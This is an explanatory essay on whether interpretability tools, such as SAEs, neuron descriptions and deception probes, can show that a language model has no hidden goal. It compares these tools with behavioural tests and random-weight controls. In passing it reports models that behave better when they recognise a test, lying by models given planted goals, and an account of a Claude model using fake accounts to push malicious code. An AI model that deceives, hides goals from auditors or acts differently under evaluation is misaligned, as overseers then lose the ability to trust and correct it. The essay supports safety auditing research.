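Better labels would not settle whether a model lacks a particular piece of dangerous knowledge. Amodei suggested in 2025 that people might be able to characterise a model's dangerous knowledge if they could look inside it. But to rule out a particular piece of knowledge this way, they would need to understand nearly everything relevant in the model.

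Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the deception paper, argued in the same year that interpretability is unlikely to become that reliable. The tools miss things, and researchers have no answer key with which to measure how much. Models seem to contain a clean, understandable structure alongside a long tail of special rules and partly learned patterns. Nanda guesses that important abilities, including deception, belong to the clean part, but cannot be sure. Nobody knows whether an auditor would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before concluding that it contains no mechanism for deception. Nanda is more optimistic about using interpretability to show that a model *is* misaligned.

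This argument is about very high reliability, perhaps a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and about systems far more capable than people. Nanda accepts that less reliable tools could still make earlier systems safer and declines to predict what large numbers of AI researchers might discover.

In 2024 the unexplained part was large. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (Bushnaq, 2024) reported that replacing a model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction usually made its predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers often made this damage look small by reporting it as a modest rise in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. For a good model, even a small rise can undo the gains from a great deal of training.

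A small rise in average loss can also hide the loss of a rare behaviour. If a mechanism matters on a share p of tokens, and removing it raises the loss on those tokens by d, then

rise in average loss = p × d

Suppose a hidden goal affects one token in a million, and removing it raises the loss on that token by 10. The average loss rises by only 0.00001. If the average was 2, an explanation that left out the goal would still account for 99.9995% of it. An auditor who wants to rule out rare behaviour therefore cannot rely on average loss to show that an explanation is complete.

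### Readable neurons

In 2026 researchers found that more of a model may be readable than they had believed. In this work, a neuron is a unit in one of the model's layers that produces one number. Many researchers had given up on reading neurons directly because a single neuron often seemed to respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, from an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. SAEs became popular as a way to separate such mixtures.

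*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) showed that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, went further. It counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of the poles had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and only 2% to 4% were not yet understood. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

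Cammarata thinks many apparent mixtures come from a neuron's original function branching out. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" later came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The percentages depend on what counts as one function. Cammarata presents the whole account as a working hypothesis.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested parts of it in a second Goodfire paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in another Qwen model, the loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. When the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted the activity that the judge predicted for it, they reversed 73% of the damage that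 could be reversed. The predictions worked best where the neuron was strongly active, and some neurons had several unrelated functions.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme, studied what neurons add to a model's output. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Changing a fact usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

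For an auditor, the main advantage of neurons is that the full list is available without training a second network, whereas an SAE may have no feature for a concept. Using neurons could also reduce the need for labelled examples when building a tool. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. For detecting harmful text, however, neurons usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Auditors also still need known cases to measure how much a detector misses, however it was built.

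A complete list can also leave much unexplained. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) repeated Goodfire's loss test on 23 open models. Larger models needed more neurons on each token, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. These figures imply that the largest model has about 1.3 million neurons, each with two poles. If 2% to 4% of those poles were not understood, as in Cammarata's audits, that would be roughly 53,000 to 106,000 poles.

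A short label can also miss what a neuron does. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron that adds the name "John" both when the subject is the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John, so an auditor searching the descriptions for that name would have missed the neuron.

The choice of test text matters too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues, in reply to Goodfire, that interpretability is most valuable for predicting behaviour in unfamiliar situations, and calls for tests on nonsense text, malicious prompts and patterns the model has to learn on the spot. Neurons that are easy to read on ordinary text may be harder to read in the situations where a hidden goal becomes active.

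Even if every neuron had a correct description, a goal might not have a neuron of its own. Smith and colleagues compare this to a chess program that often attacks by moving one piece out of another's way. An opponent can learn to expect the move, but the program may have no component for it, because it finds the move anew each time by searching for good moves. If a model's deception arose similarly, an auditor could understand every part and still have to work out what the parts do together.

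In principle, a developer could avoid the problem by removing every part of the model that nobody understands and releasing the rest. The deleted part could not then contain an active hidden goal. Goodfire's loss test kept the strongest neurons on each token rather than removing a fixed set, so a neuron that was quiet on ordinary text but strong when a hidden goal became active would have survived. A developer who removed a fixed set would still have to show that the rest was harmless, and the model might lose much of its ability.

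### The double standard

The remaining premise is that a sufficiently capable model might evade a detector, in which case a miss rate measured on other models would be too low. A developer can reply that its model is not capable enough to do this, as Anthropic did in its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, but it then needs separate evidence for that claim.

Defenders of interpretability can object that behavioural tests fail the same standard. A tester who questions a model about its goals also needs examples with reliable labels, and Smith and colleagues acknowledge that many of the problems they describe apply to such questioning. Behavioural tests also cover only a small share of the situations a model will meet, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and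 Anthropic disagree about why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better. The cause could be improved training or awareness of being evaluated, and either would lead to good behaviour in a test.

The objection works against anyone who rejects an interpretability suite but accepts a claim of absence based on behavioural tests, but it does not strengthen the suite's own claim of absence. Nanda made the reverse complaint, that people who stress the flaws of behavioural tests often overlook equally basic flaws in interpretability.

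Nanda thinks an unreliable tool is still worth having if its mistakes differ from those of the other tests. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30 of 100 bad models. A probe that detects only 12 of the 100 would reduce the misses to 18 if all 12 were among those 30. A probe that detects 70 would add nothing if the behavioural tests had already caught the same 70.

Some evidence suggests that the probe and self-report make different mistakes. The detection rates that Hollinsworth and colleagues measured imply that the probe caught, and self-report missed, at least 35% of one model's lies about flattering Anthropic staff. For the model that secretly assumed its user was a man, self-report caught at least 36% of the lies that the probe missed. An auditor who used both would catch more lies but would also get some extra false alarms. However, these models' goals were planted, and measuring how much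 the mistakes overlap for natural goals would again require reliable labels.

The signal also has to be real. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists showed pictures of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis did not correct for the number of comparisons it made, so it found activity that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. Méloux and colleagues note that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of neural networks with random weights. They want researchers to treat each explanation as a statistical estimate, state its uncertainty and test it against specific alternatives.

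Researchers can test a suite for false alarms without labeling a model's beliefs by running it on a network with random weights. Such a network has no hidden goal, so any goal the suite reports is a false alarm. The false alarm rate may differ for a trained model, but if a suite fails this check, auditors have no grounds for treating its reports as useful evidence. There is no equally simple control for missed goals, because researchers would need a network that certainly has a hidden goal.

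### Claims that each side would accept

The two sides disagree less about what auditors may sign today than the general argument suggests.

| Claim | Someone who accepts the argument | Someone who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| The suite led us to X, and other evidence confirms it | Accepts | Accepts |
| We ran these tests and found nothing | Accepts it as a record of the work | Accepts it as a record of the work |
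| The suite misses 40% of the planted goals in our test set | Accepts it for that test set only | Accepts it, and uses it as a rough guide to similar models |
| The clean result makes a hidden goal less likely | May accept it, but would not say by how much | Accepts it, and would estimate a range |
| The model does not have X | Rejects it for any suite | Rejects it for now, but thinks better examples and tools could support it |

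Nanda is pessimistic about reaching near-certainty but still thinks deception detectors are worth developing. These positions are consistent because a detector could be good enough to identify which models need a closer look long before it was good enough to clear one.

The last claim is also easier to support for some properties than for others. "The model does not have a hidden goal" covers goals that nobody has thought of, and the auditor would need the kind of examples that researchers still struggle to label. "The model cannot complete these 50 hacking tasks, even after training on similar ones" names the tasks and the conditions, and a computer can check the results. Someone who accepts the whole argument about hidden goals could still sign the second statement, but the evidence for it would come mainly from the model's performance, not its activations.
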